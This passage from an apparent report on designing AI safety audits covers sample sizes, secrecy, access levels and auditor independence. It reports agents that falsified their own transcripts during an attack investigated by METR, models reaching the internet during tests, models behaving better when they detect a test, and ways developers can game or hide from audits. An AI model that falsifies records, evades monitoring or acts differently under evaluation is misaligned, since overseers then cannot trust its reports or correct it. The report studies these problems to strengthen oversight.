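3. An inspector who finds a violation puts the person in the heavy group.

In equilibrium, everyone under heavy inspection complies and everyone under light inspection cheats. People comply to earn a period of light inspection, when they can cheat. Their good record is real but shows only how they behave under heavy inspection. Factory switching rules have a similar structure and avoid this problem only because machines don't plan ahead.

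The request claim can illustrate how a developer might exploit a clean record. Suppose that record has reduced the audit from 299 tests to 98, and the penalty for getting caught, including the value of losing that reduction, is 60% of the gain from an ordinary violation. The auditor then needs a detection probability of 62.5%, which 98 tests are just enough to provide. Now suppose the developer is about to launch its most important model, and a violation is worth ten times as much. The same penalty is only 6% of the gain, and deterrence takes 286 tests. A company could keep every promise for years while little depended on them, then break one when it mattered. The auditor should therefore suspend the reduction when the stakes rise, even if the record is still perfect.

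Harsher punishment reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Greenberg suggested in 1984 that anyone caught cheating while in a designated group should be inspected every time from then on. According to Solan and Zhao, this makes violations as rare as the authorities like, even with few inspections, but only if people are extremely patient. A company is unlikely to be that patient if it expects one launch to decide its future.

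Solan and Zhao look for the best scheme when one inspector monitors two firms, can visit only one at a time, and can impose only a penalty smaller than the gain from cheating. To deter a firm in a single period, the inspector must then visit it with probability above one half, which is impossible for both firms at once. They prove that no scheme stops all cheating. In their solution, a firm that passes an inspection earns tokens, and the firm with more tokens faces fewer inspections. A firm caught cheating is inspected in every period from then on. Eventually one firm gets an occasional period without any inspection, and it cheats in those periods.

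In their numerical example, the penalty is 70% of the gain and each period counts 90% as much as the one before. The discounted number of violations is 0.36, compared with 7.5 under Greenberg's scheme. The improvement comes from postponing the reward as long as possible, so the firm keeps behaving well to get it.

A tax office might accept that bargain, because it wants as few violations as possible overall. An auditor who vouches for each safety claim separately can't, because somebody relies on the claim that the developer is allowed to break. Auditors can still use the theory's threat of withdrawing a reward, but the reward should be something other than a period without inspection, such as a faster start to the audit or a stricter claim in the published report.

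### Why some full-size audits must remain

Auditors could guard against developers exploiting discounts by giving some of them a full-size audit at random, including those with the best records, but for deterrence alone this uses more tests than necessary. At P = 9, the auditor can run 11 tests on every claim, or run the full 299 on about one claim in ten and none on the rest. Both give a detection probability of 10%, but the full-size audits use an average of 31 tests per claim. They use more because the early tests in an audit add the most to the detection probability. The first 11 raise it by 10 percentage points, and the last 11 of the 299 raise it by only 0.6.

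The better reason for full-size audits is that they show whether deterrence is working. Suppose the auditor has overestimated P, and all 100 developers with good records have let their failure rates rise to 1%. If each gets an audit of 11 tests, about ten will fail, and it will look as if only a few developers have a problem. If the auditor instead picks ten developers at random for full-size audits, nine or ten of them will probably fail, making it clear that the problem is widespread.

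If 20 randomly chosen claims with a discount all pass a full-size audit, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 14% of all such claims would fail one. These full-size audits test the discount, like van Batenburg's later checks of skipped items. Without them, a bad model could pass a light audit by luck, and that pass would help justify the next light audit.

The choice of which audits are full-size has to be random, and it has to stay hidden from the developer until the model and the claim are fixed. If the auditor picks developers that seem suspicious, the results provide no evidence about those that seem trustworthy, which are the ones with the discount. A developer that learns of the choice too early can prepare for the full-size audit and relax for the others. A developer can reasonably ask for its contract to state the probability of a full-size audit, so that it can budget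 for the cost.

### What the developer may know in advance

Announcing the number of tests helps to deter violations, but revealing which tests will be run weakens deterrence. Ticket inspections in Munich are an example. In Avenhaus's model of fare dodging, fines should just cover the cost of inspections, but a newspaper reported in 1997 that Munich's fines covered only about half. Avenhaus suspects this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before being checked.

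*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about what an auditor of AI systems has to keep secret. It considers companies whose systems make yes-or-no decisions about people. The auditor checks whether two groups, such as men and women, get a "yes" equally often, but the company may give the auditor different answers from those it gives its users.

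In their paper, the auditor's "prior" is the set of models that the auditor could reasonably expect, given the task, rather than a probability distribution over failure rates like the beta priors used so far. The auditor checks whether the answers are fair and whether they could have come from a model in this set. If the answers are fair but don't fit any expected model, the auditor concludes that the company is manipulating the audit.

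Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the company knows the set, it can always pass both checks, so the prior gives no protection. The proof takes only a few lines, because most of the work is in the assumptions:

- The expected set includes the company's real model, so an honest company never looks dishonest.
- The set also includes at least one fair model. Otherwise the auditor could condemn the company without an audit.
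- The company can tell which queries come from the auditor, and it sees all of them before it answers any.

The last assumption is deliberately pessimistic. In practice, auditors usually send queries one at a time, which makes manipulation harder.

The proposed remedy is a private dataset. The auditor collects examples with known correct answers from independent sources and doesn't show them to the company. If the company's answers disagree with too many of the correct ones, the auditor suspects manipulation. The chance of catching a manipulating company depends on the number of examples, how much disagreement the auditor tolerates, and how unequally the correct answers treat the two groups. If they treat both groups equally, the method cannot detect manipulation. The calculation of the exact probability assumes that every model in the expected set is equally likely, because the auditor has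 no better information.

The experiments used two public datasets, one of Minnesota census records for predicting who had a job and one of celebrity photographs for predicting features such as a smile. A company could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups, depending on the case. As the number of examples rose from 100 to 5,000, the difference a company could hide shrank to zero in one of the four cases, recognising a smile. Honest models make few mistakes on this easy task, so the auditor can set a strict limit. In the other three cases, a company could still hide some unfairness even with the largest samples.

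That seriously limits how much more tests can do to solve the problem. The limitation may be worse for the request claim, because an open-ended request has no single correct answer to compare the model's reply with. The experiments involved only small models with yes-or-no outputs, so they don't show how large the effect would be for a chatbot.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) also finds that choosing queries cleverly may not help an auditor. It considers a company that answers truthfully during the audit but may change its model afterwards, as long as the model keeps giving the same answers to the audited queries. If the model is flexible enough to fit any data, those answers place no restriction on its answers to other queries, and no strategy for choosing queries does better than random sampling. Godinot and colleagues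 hope their work will persuade regulators to demand more than the ability to send queries, and some kinds of access would let an auditor notice that a company had substituted one model for another.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention a collaboration between Meta and independent scientists that drew criticism because Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. Such a difference doesn't prove intent to deceive, but it makes the results a poor guide to ordinary use. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can cause the same problem without any decision by the company. This is a good reason to follow Chiodo's advice, in Krywko's 2026 article, to sample models when they don't appear to detect a test.

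An auditor can therefore be open about most of the rules. A developer that knows the auditor's beta prior can calculate how many tests to expect, but this does no harm if the auditor chose that number with deterrence in mind. The auditor should keep the selected requests and tickets secret until the developer can no longer prepare for them, and should keep any private reference data secret for as long as the data are in use.

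## What access does the auditor need?

An auditor who sees only part of the evidence can reach the wrong verdict no matter how large the sample is. Suppose a safe developer always passes. An unsafe developer's model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests, but there is a probability ε (epsilon) that the auditor gets a filtered picture with all the failures missing. The company may have removed them on purpose, or someone may have exported the wrong log. An unsafe developer can then pass n tests either because of the filter or by luck:

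probability of passing = ε + (1 − ε) × 0.99^n

The likelihood ratio of a clean result is 1 divided by this probability. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but ε stays the same, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/ε.

| Chance of a filtered picture (ε) | Likelihood ratio after 299 clean tests | After 915 clean tests | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | about 9,900 | none |
| 1% | 17 | 99 | 100 |
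| 5% | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 5 |

At an ε of 5%, tripling the sample from 299 to 915 only doubles the ratio, and further tests add almost nothing, so an auditor who started at even odds can never become more than about 95% confident in the developer. Kaur's regulator, who needs a ratio of 100 at even odds, could release the model only if ε were below 1%. Better access can also reduce the number of tests needed. Cutting ε from 5% to 1% raises the ratio after 299 tests from 10 to 17. Reaching 17 with ε still at 5% would take 464 tests.

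The same limit applies to every past audit used to set the prior. Suppose a developer has passed five audits of 299 tests each, with an ε of 5%. If the risk of a filtered picture were independent in each audit, the five ratios would multiply to about 116,000. But if the same staff exported the same incomplete log every year, the combined ratio would be at most 20, about twice that of a single audit. The second case is more realistic, because an unnoticed gap will probably persist from one year to the next.

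In *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which access determines what the auditor has to assume. The starting hypothesis determines who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that the developer complies, missing evidence helps the developer. The sampling plans for the request claim presume that the developer does not comply, so missing evidence should count against it.

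Nobody can measure ε directly, but an auditor can identify the ways failures might be missed and block them one at a time.

### Complete lists and a free choice

The auditor needs a *complete sampling frame*, because even reading all 400 tickets would not uncover incidents that never got one. The auditor has to check for such gaps from outside the ticket list, for example by drawing 59 random alerts from the company's security monitoring and looking for the ticket that each should have produced. If all 59 have one, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such alerts lack a ticket. For the request claim, the auditor can send requests from ordinary user accounts and look for them in the traffic log.

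*Selection by the auditor* prevents cherry-picking. If 20 of the 400 tickets lack a proper review and the company chooses the sample, it can leave those 20 out. The company should commit to the list before the auditor generates the random numbers, for example by giving the auditor a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Edit histories can show whether staff repaired a ticket after learning that the auditor had picked it.

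*Complete incident logs* keep the auditor from treating a lack of reported incidents as evidence of safety. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026 in which its models had reached the open internet during tests. It discovered a fourth, from January, only in August, so an auditor who read an honest log in July could not have found it there.

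An auditor can use two separate searches to estimate roughly how many incidents are missing. Suppose the company's log contains 40 incidents, and an independent scan of the same period finds 20, of which 15 are in the log. The log then seems to include about three quarters of all incidents, which suggests a true total of about 53. This estimate is probably too low, because conspicuous incidents are likely to turn up in both searches. Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers can reveal some incidents that neither search would find.

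### The right system

The auditor also needs *proof that the tested version is the deployed one*. Without it, a good result may apply to a system nobody uses. Brundage and colleagues point out that the same model can behave differently after a change to its standing instructions, filters or tools, or to the rules for which model answers which user. They suggest that auditors build a statistical signature of the audited model's answers and compare it with the deployed model's.

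Ordinary accounts are useful here too. If the company randomly gives 10% of users a version without the safety filter, requests from 29 separate accounts have a 95% chance of reaching that version at least once. To recognise it, the auditor should send requests that the filter would normally block.

To check a claim about the whole company, an auditor needs access to internal models as well as models that match the public versions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible for the July attack was an internal research prototype, not intended for release. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed that model.

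*Repeating some of the developer's own tests* guards against mistaken or fabricated results. The auditor should choose which tests to repeat and decide beforehand how large a difference would count as a discrepancy, because a model's answers vary between runs. Suppose a system card reports 50 results and five are wrong. Repeating ten at random has a 69% chance of including at least one of the five, and repeating 20 has a 93% chance. To repeat a test, the auditor needs the original prompts, the settings and the program that judged the answers.

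### The tests that nobody reported

The auditor needs denominators as well as failure counts, because a count alone doesn't give a failure rate. Anthropic found its four incidents by scanning about 481 million transcripts, which is one per 120 million. But most of those transcripts probably came from runs that had no chance of reaching the internet by mistake. The rate among misconfigured runs, the one that matters for judging the models' behaviour, must be far higher. The auditor should therefore ask how many runs could have produced the failure and check the answer against independent records such as usage logs.

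*Abandoned and unfavourable tests* matter because a developer can report only its best attempt. If a model has a 1% failure rate and the developer runs the 299-test plan ten times with new prompts, the chance of at least one pass is 40%, compared with 5% for a single run. To prevent this, the developer can register each test before running it, and the auditor can search computing records for test runs without a reported result. Brundage and colleagues warn that accounting for all of a company's computing is technically hard, so auditors with limited access will have to trust much of what the developer tells them about it.

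Outside reviews can also go unpublished. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of outside evaluators at Anthropic, and those on the lowest tier need the company's permission to publish. An auditor who builds a prior from such reviews should ask how many were not published.

### Black-box, internal and documentary access

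Most of these conditions concern documents and logs rather than the inside of the model. Debates about access have often focused on the model, but Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, already separated the two. They distinguished four types of access:

- **Black-box:** the auditor sends requests and reads the answers.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
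- **White-box:** the auditor can examine all the model's internal numbers and retrain it.
- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor sees how the company built, tested and deployed the model, including its code, data and internal results.

Black-box access is enough to run the 299 tests of the request claim. White-box access also lets an auditor search for faults that ordinary requests rarely trigger. For instance, the auditor can retrain the model slightly to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. But even complete white-box access would not help an auditor check the ticket claim or find out how many tests the developer abandoned. Both tasks require outside-the-box access, which this report calls documentary access.

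Cen and Alur's longer paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), argues that black-box access should be the minimum because it gives direct evidence about the actual system and lets the auditor try situations that haven't occurred yet. Good training data or procedures, by contrast, don't guarantee a good model. The paper also describes black-box results as guaranteed to match behaviour in practice. That holds only if the auditor tests the deployed version and the system treats the auditor like any other user.

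Casper and colleagues don't dispute that black-box tests are useful, but they object that a company that knows the tests can correct the answers to those tests and leave the underlying fault in place. The two positions are compatible in an audit's sampling calculations, where black-box tests supply the sample and the other kinds of access reduce ε.

In early 2024, outside audits of leading models mostly relied on black-box access, as far as the public knew. Auditors have since gained more access. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR received the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review and some of the underlying test data. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, four companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) for its Frontier Risk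 Report of May 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessment staff.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combined access, time and trust into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. The levels differ most in what the auditor assumes about the company's honesty.

| Level | What the auditor assumes | Main access | Duration and estimated cost |
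|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's statements are largely true | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | The company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and the sampled areas are typical | Grey-box access; samples of test logs; computing and incident records; interviews across the company | Months; $1 million or more |
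| AAL-3 | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Only unknown methods of evasion could defeat the checks | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but not a gap between the company's documents and its practice. At AAL-2, auditors can also detect carelessness and cherry-picked results, though probably not sophisticated fraud. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 draws on arms control and is meant to detect even small hidden training runs.

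Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026. The access needed for AAL-2 now seems obtainable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. That study estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving and did not verify a safety claim, so it doesn't prove that a full AAL-2 audit is practical. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 at the earliest and AAL-4 by late 2027, but both dates were uncertain and depended on large investments.

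The proposal doesn't tie its levels to sample sizes, so we have to use what each level can detect to infer which could justify a smaller sample. AAL-1 looks too weak. Suppose an unsafe company had a 20% chance of passing because the auditor took its statements at face value. Passing any number of audits with that same gap could then multiply the odds that the company is safe by at most five.

AAL-2 is the lowest level that covers most of the access conditions, at least in the areas the auditor samples. It could support a reduced sample for claims like the ticket claim, where carelessness is more likely than organised deception. The assumption behind AAL-2 is least safe when a company has a lot to gain from deceiving the auditor, so a reduced sample would then need AAL-3.

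The earlier audits must also have had the required level of access. Better access this year allows stronger tests this year, but last year's clean result is still limited by last year's access unless the auditor can check the old records.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much filtered information can leave out, even when the company cooperates. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

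For the first two visits, OpenAI gave METR about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR also had the contents of the agents' message board, so it could test whether the transcripts were complete. It drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of the 15 messages related to the attack, it could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

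OpenAI then invited METR back and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, partly overlapping with the earlier ones, this time using a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the board. METR drew another 100 messages and found the likely author of 99 in the transcripts. On that sample alone, the 95% upper bound on the share of messages from missing agents is 4.7%. METR estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity, but that the transcripts covered only a bit over 90% of it because many had gaps.

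The larger set changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. It found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and all of them were small experiments. It saw no sign of anything more ambitious but could not rule it out.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation: running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. At OpenAI, METR interviewed nine researchers in some depth and got nearly complete transcripts, but it could not run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how the company planned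 to prevent another attack. METR therefore learned a lot about what the agents did but could not judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

There was also more material than people could read, so METR left most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found several errors in the agents' work and expected that others remained. A complete sampling frame doesn't help much if the auditor can't trust the analysis. Having people closely read a random selection of transcripts would have been a useful check on the agents' summaries.

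OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could describe the scope and terms, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR also admitted that while drafting the report it had considered whether a harsh one would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

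### Confidentiality and security

Developers have serious reasons for limiting access. A model can be stolen from an auditor who holds a copy, and an auditor who works for several companies may carry ideas between them. Privacy law and export controls restrict who may see some of the data. Cen and Alur also cite provisions in the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act that require authorities to respect trade secrets during official checks.

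Attackers target auditors too. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year that involved outsiders. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. METR believes the outsiders reached no sensitive information in either case, but a similar theft could be much worse if the key gave access to an unreleased model.

Much of this risk comes from moving material out of the company, which an audit often doesn't require. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, where auditors can run any analysis on a model but can't copy it. Auditors can also work on the company's premises and equipment, as METR did at OpenAI. For the most sensitive records, Brundage and colleagues suggest using "clean teams", a practice from company mergers in which a small group may see confidential material but takes no part in decisions where that would create a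 conflict of interest. Technical protections are less mature. One system that protects both the model and the auditor's tests has had trials with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small models not in commercial use.

Another proposal is to give the most sensitive work to governments. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and found that public bodies were more involved where the information was sensitive and claims were costly to verify. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests of AI models, while private firms do most black-box tests and governance audits under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. They did not measure which division of work between public and private bodies works best.

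These arrangements address what the auditor can see, but companies also worry about what the auditor publishes. After METR's autumn study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae. In a defence reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

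That is a reasonable argument for hiding the causes of faster progress, but a much weaker one for hiding the number of tests, the number of failures or how the auditor chose the sample, since these reveal little about how to build a model. Under the narrower agreement for METR's researchers inside Anthropic, the company can ask for removals only in defined categories, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. Brundage and colleagues would also let boards and some regulators read the full report. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

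Redactions don't change what the auditor knows, but they make everyone else rely on the auditor's judgement and independence. Suppose good access has reduced the auditor's ε to 1%, so a clean result could have a likelihood ratio of up to 100. If a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the auditor would have passed an unsafe developer anyway, through poor judgement or pressure from the client, the ratio for that reader is at most about 17.

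## How independent must the auditor be?

An auditor who depends on the developer may pass a model that should have failed. If a later auditor counts that pass as part of the developer's track record, the developer gets credit for tests that revealed nothing.

Take the 200 old clean tests that cut the sample for the request claim to 98. Suppose there is a probability λ (lambda) that the earlier auditor would have reported a clean run whatever the tests showed. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean report is

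λ + (1 − λ) × (1 − p)^200

The strict new auditor combines this with a uniform prior and keeps testing until the probability that the failure rate exceeds 1% falls to 5%.

| Chance that the earlier auditor was lenient (λ) | New clean tests needed | Tests saved by the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 200 |
| 5% | 151 | 147 |
| 20% | 211 | 87 |
| 50% | 260 | 38 |
| 100% | 298 | 0 |

Even a 5% chance that the auditor is lenient removes about a quarter of the saving. A model that fails 3% of the time has only a 0.2% chance of answering 200 requests without a failure. If such a model gets a clean report, leniency is a much more likely explanation than luck.

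As with filtered logs, more clean audits help only if the reasons to doubt them are independent. If five auditors are all lenient for the same reason, perhaps because they need the developers' business, their five clean audits provide little more evidence than one.

### Appointment, payment, publication and oversight

How lenient an auditor is likely to be depends on who appoints them, who pays them, who decides what to publish, and who checks their work.

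Who appoints the auditor matters because a developer given the choice can pick a lenient one. Suppose one auditor in ten passes everyone and the rest use the 299-test plan. If the auditor is chosen at random, a model with a 1% failure rate passes 14.5% of the time. If the developer chooses and knows the auditors' reputations, it can pick one who passes everyone, so the model passes every time.

Payment can influence an auditor's verdict even when the fee doesn't depend on the verdict, because the auditor wants next year's contract. The fee can also be too low to cover the tests. A developer that controls publication can keep bad reports out of its record. And if nobody checks the auditor's work, the auditor faces no penalty for being lenient.

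An audit can meet one of these conditions and fail another. METR's investigation at OpenAI was unpaid, for example, but OpenAI chose the investigators and could redact their report. Brundage and colleagues write that developers who give outsiders deeper access typically use individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that these developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

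### An experiment with 473 factories

The best evidence on these conditions comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The High Court, which created the system, had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed inaccurate reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost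 around 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and chose 233 at random for the new rules, which applied in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
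2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are called *back-checks*.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the rest got 35,000.

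The other 240 plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of these plants, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

Those readings showed that auditors under the old system had made up numbers. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. In the back-checks, 59% of plants were above the limit and only 19% were in the band. A regulator can look for this kind of bunching without back-checks. An AI regulator with enough audit reports could check whether reported failure rates cluster just under the tolerable rate.

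The first two rows of the table give the results for all pollutants together. The other two follow from them by arithmetic.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported as compliant | at least 65% | at least 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a compliant report | at most 1.5 | at most 7 |

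Under the old system, a compliant report was very weak evidence. Five such reports with independent errors would have a combined ratio of only about 9, not much higher than that of a single report under the new rules. But the reform didn't end false reporting. For smoke particles, auditors still placed 39% of the plants in the band just below the limit, while back-checks found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The reform therefore can't have worked only by attracting more honest auditors.

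About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from honest reports, since the regulator usually threatened closure or cut off the electricity only when pollution was many times the limit.

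### What the experiment can't separate

Every plant under the new rules was subject to all the changes at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still take a bribe. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. And without a fixed fee that covers the cost of the audit, a randomly assigned auditor might again skip the measurements.

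The effect of the accuracy bonus is easier to isolate because the bonus started a year after the other new rules. The pollution that auditors reported at plants under those rules had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump at the other plants. This suggests the bonus made auditors more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time for the plants under the new rules.

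Back-checks may also work by themselves. At plants under the old rules, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check, presumably because they realised any plant could be checked. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results, since a firm that worked under both systems had the extra income in both.

A regulator who copies only one part of the reform therefore can't cite Gujarat as proof that it will work. Duflo and colleagues also warn that results might weaken over time if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. The cost was modest, at roughly $1,300 per plant, but their estimate of the benefits, $7,300 per plant, depends on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does.

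### Credit ratings and the limits of reputation

An auditor caught approving an unsafe model may lose the trust that makes its reports valuable. This threat should be strongest in a market with a few well-known firms, but even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrowers usually pay for the grade. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies suggesting that reputation did not keep these agencies honest, even though a few of them dominate the American market. In one, Griffin and Tang studied a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side. Later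 downgrades were more likely where the two teams' accuracy differed more.

Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, and two agencies may disagree for many reasons. But if the agencies differed only in method, the gap between their ratings wouldn't obviously grow with the business at stake.

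AI auditors may be even more exposed to pressure from clients than rating agencies are, because there are so few large developers. An evaluator with three clients would lose a third of its customers if one left.

### What American rules require

Illinois has gone furthest. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act, which includes following the company's own published safety framework, so many of these audits will involve claims like the ticket claim.

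The developer appoints and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the audit rules don't stop a developer that dislikes the result from hiring a different auditor the next year. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

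Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions as far as confidentiality allows. The state also gets a redacted copy, and according to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The report has to explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, but the Act's list of required contents doesn't include sample sizes.

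| | Gujarat before the reform | Gujarat after the reform | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor? | The plant | A lottery | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant, at a market price | A central pool, at a fixed rate with a later bonus for accuracy | The developer, but not according to the result |
| Who receives the report? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The developer, which sends the state and the public a redacted copy |
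| Who repeats the auditor's work? | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | The audit rules name nobody |

Illinois's rules for appointing auditors resemble Gujarat's before the reform, and the Illinois regulator will see less of each report. Illinois does forbid payments that depend on the result, which would have ruled out the crudest deals in Gujarat. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the Republican leader in the state Senate complained that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Amendments then clarified who may audit, and the final Act requires demonstrated competence and experience of working with experts in frontier model safety. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements.

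California has concentrated on who may act as an auditor. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) records that the governor approved the bill on 9 September. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* explains that it has the state qualify and designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models and systems. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A registry helps a regulator exclude incompetent auditors, but the auditors in Gujarat were also certified.

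New York's RAISE Act requires less. Like California's earlier law on frontier models, it makes large developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this a self-described policy commitment rather than a duty to have an audit.

### What developers have promised

The six technology companies that signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 agreed to have outside auditors or evaluators assess their internal controls and an independent board committee oversee the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Under the accord, an evaluator could help design a company's controls and then certify them. Desai's firm sells accredited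 AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on qualifications, but her objection is sound. Two companies could both keep the promise through audits that warrant very different values of λ.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This improves the evaluators' access more than their independence. The developers still pick the evaluators, and some of those at Anthropic need the company's permission to publish.

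Evaluators who work inside a company for months also get to know its staff and may come to share their point of view. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome much of this bias, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant.

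### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on the company's employees, who know which records to ask for and which results look odd. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely employees can talk.

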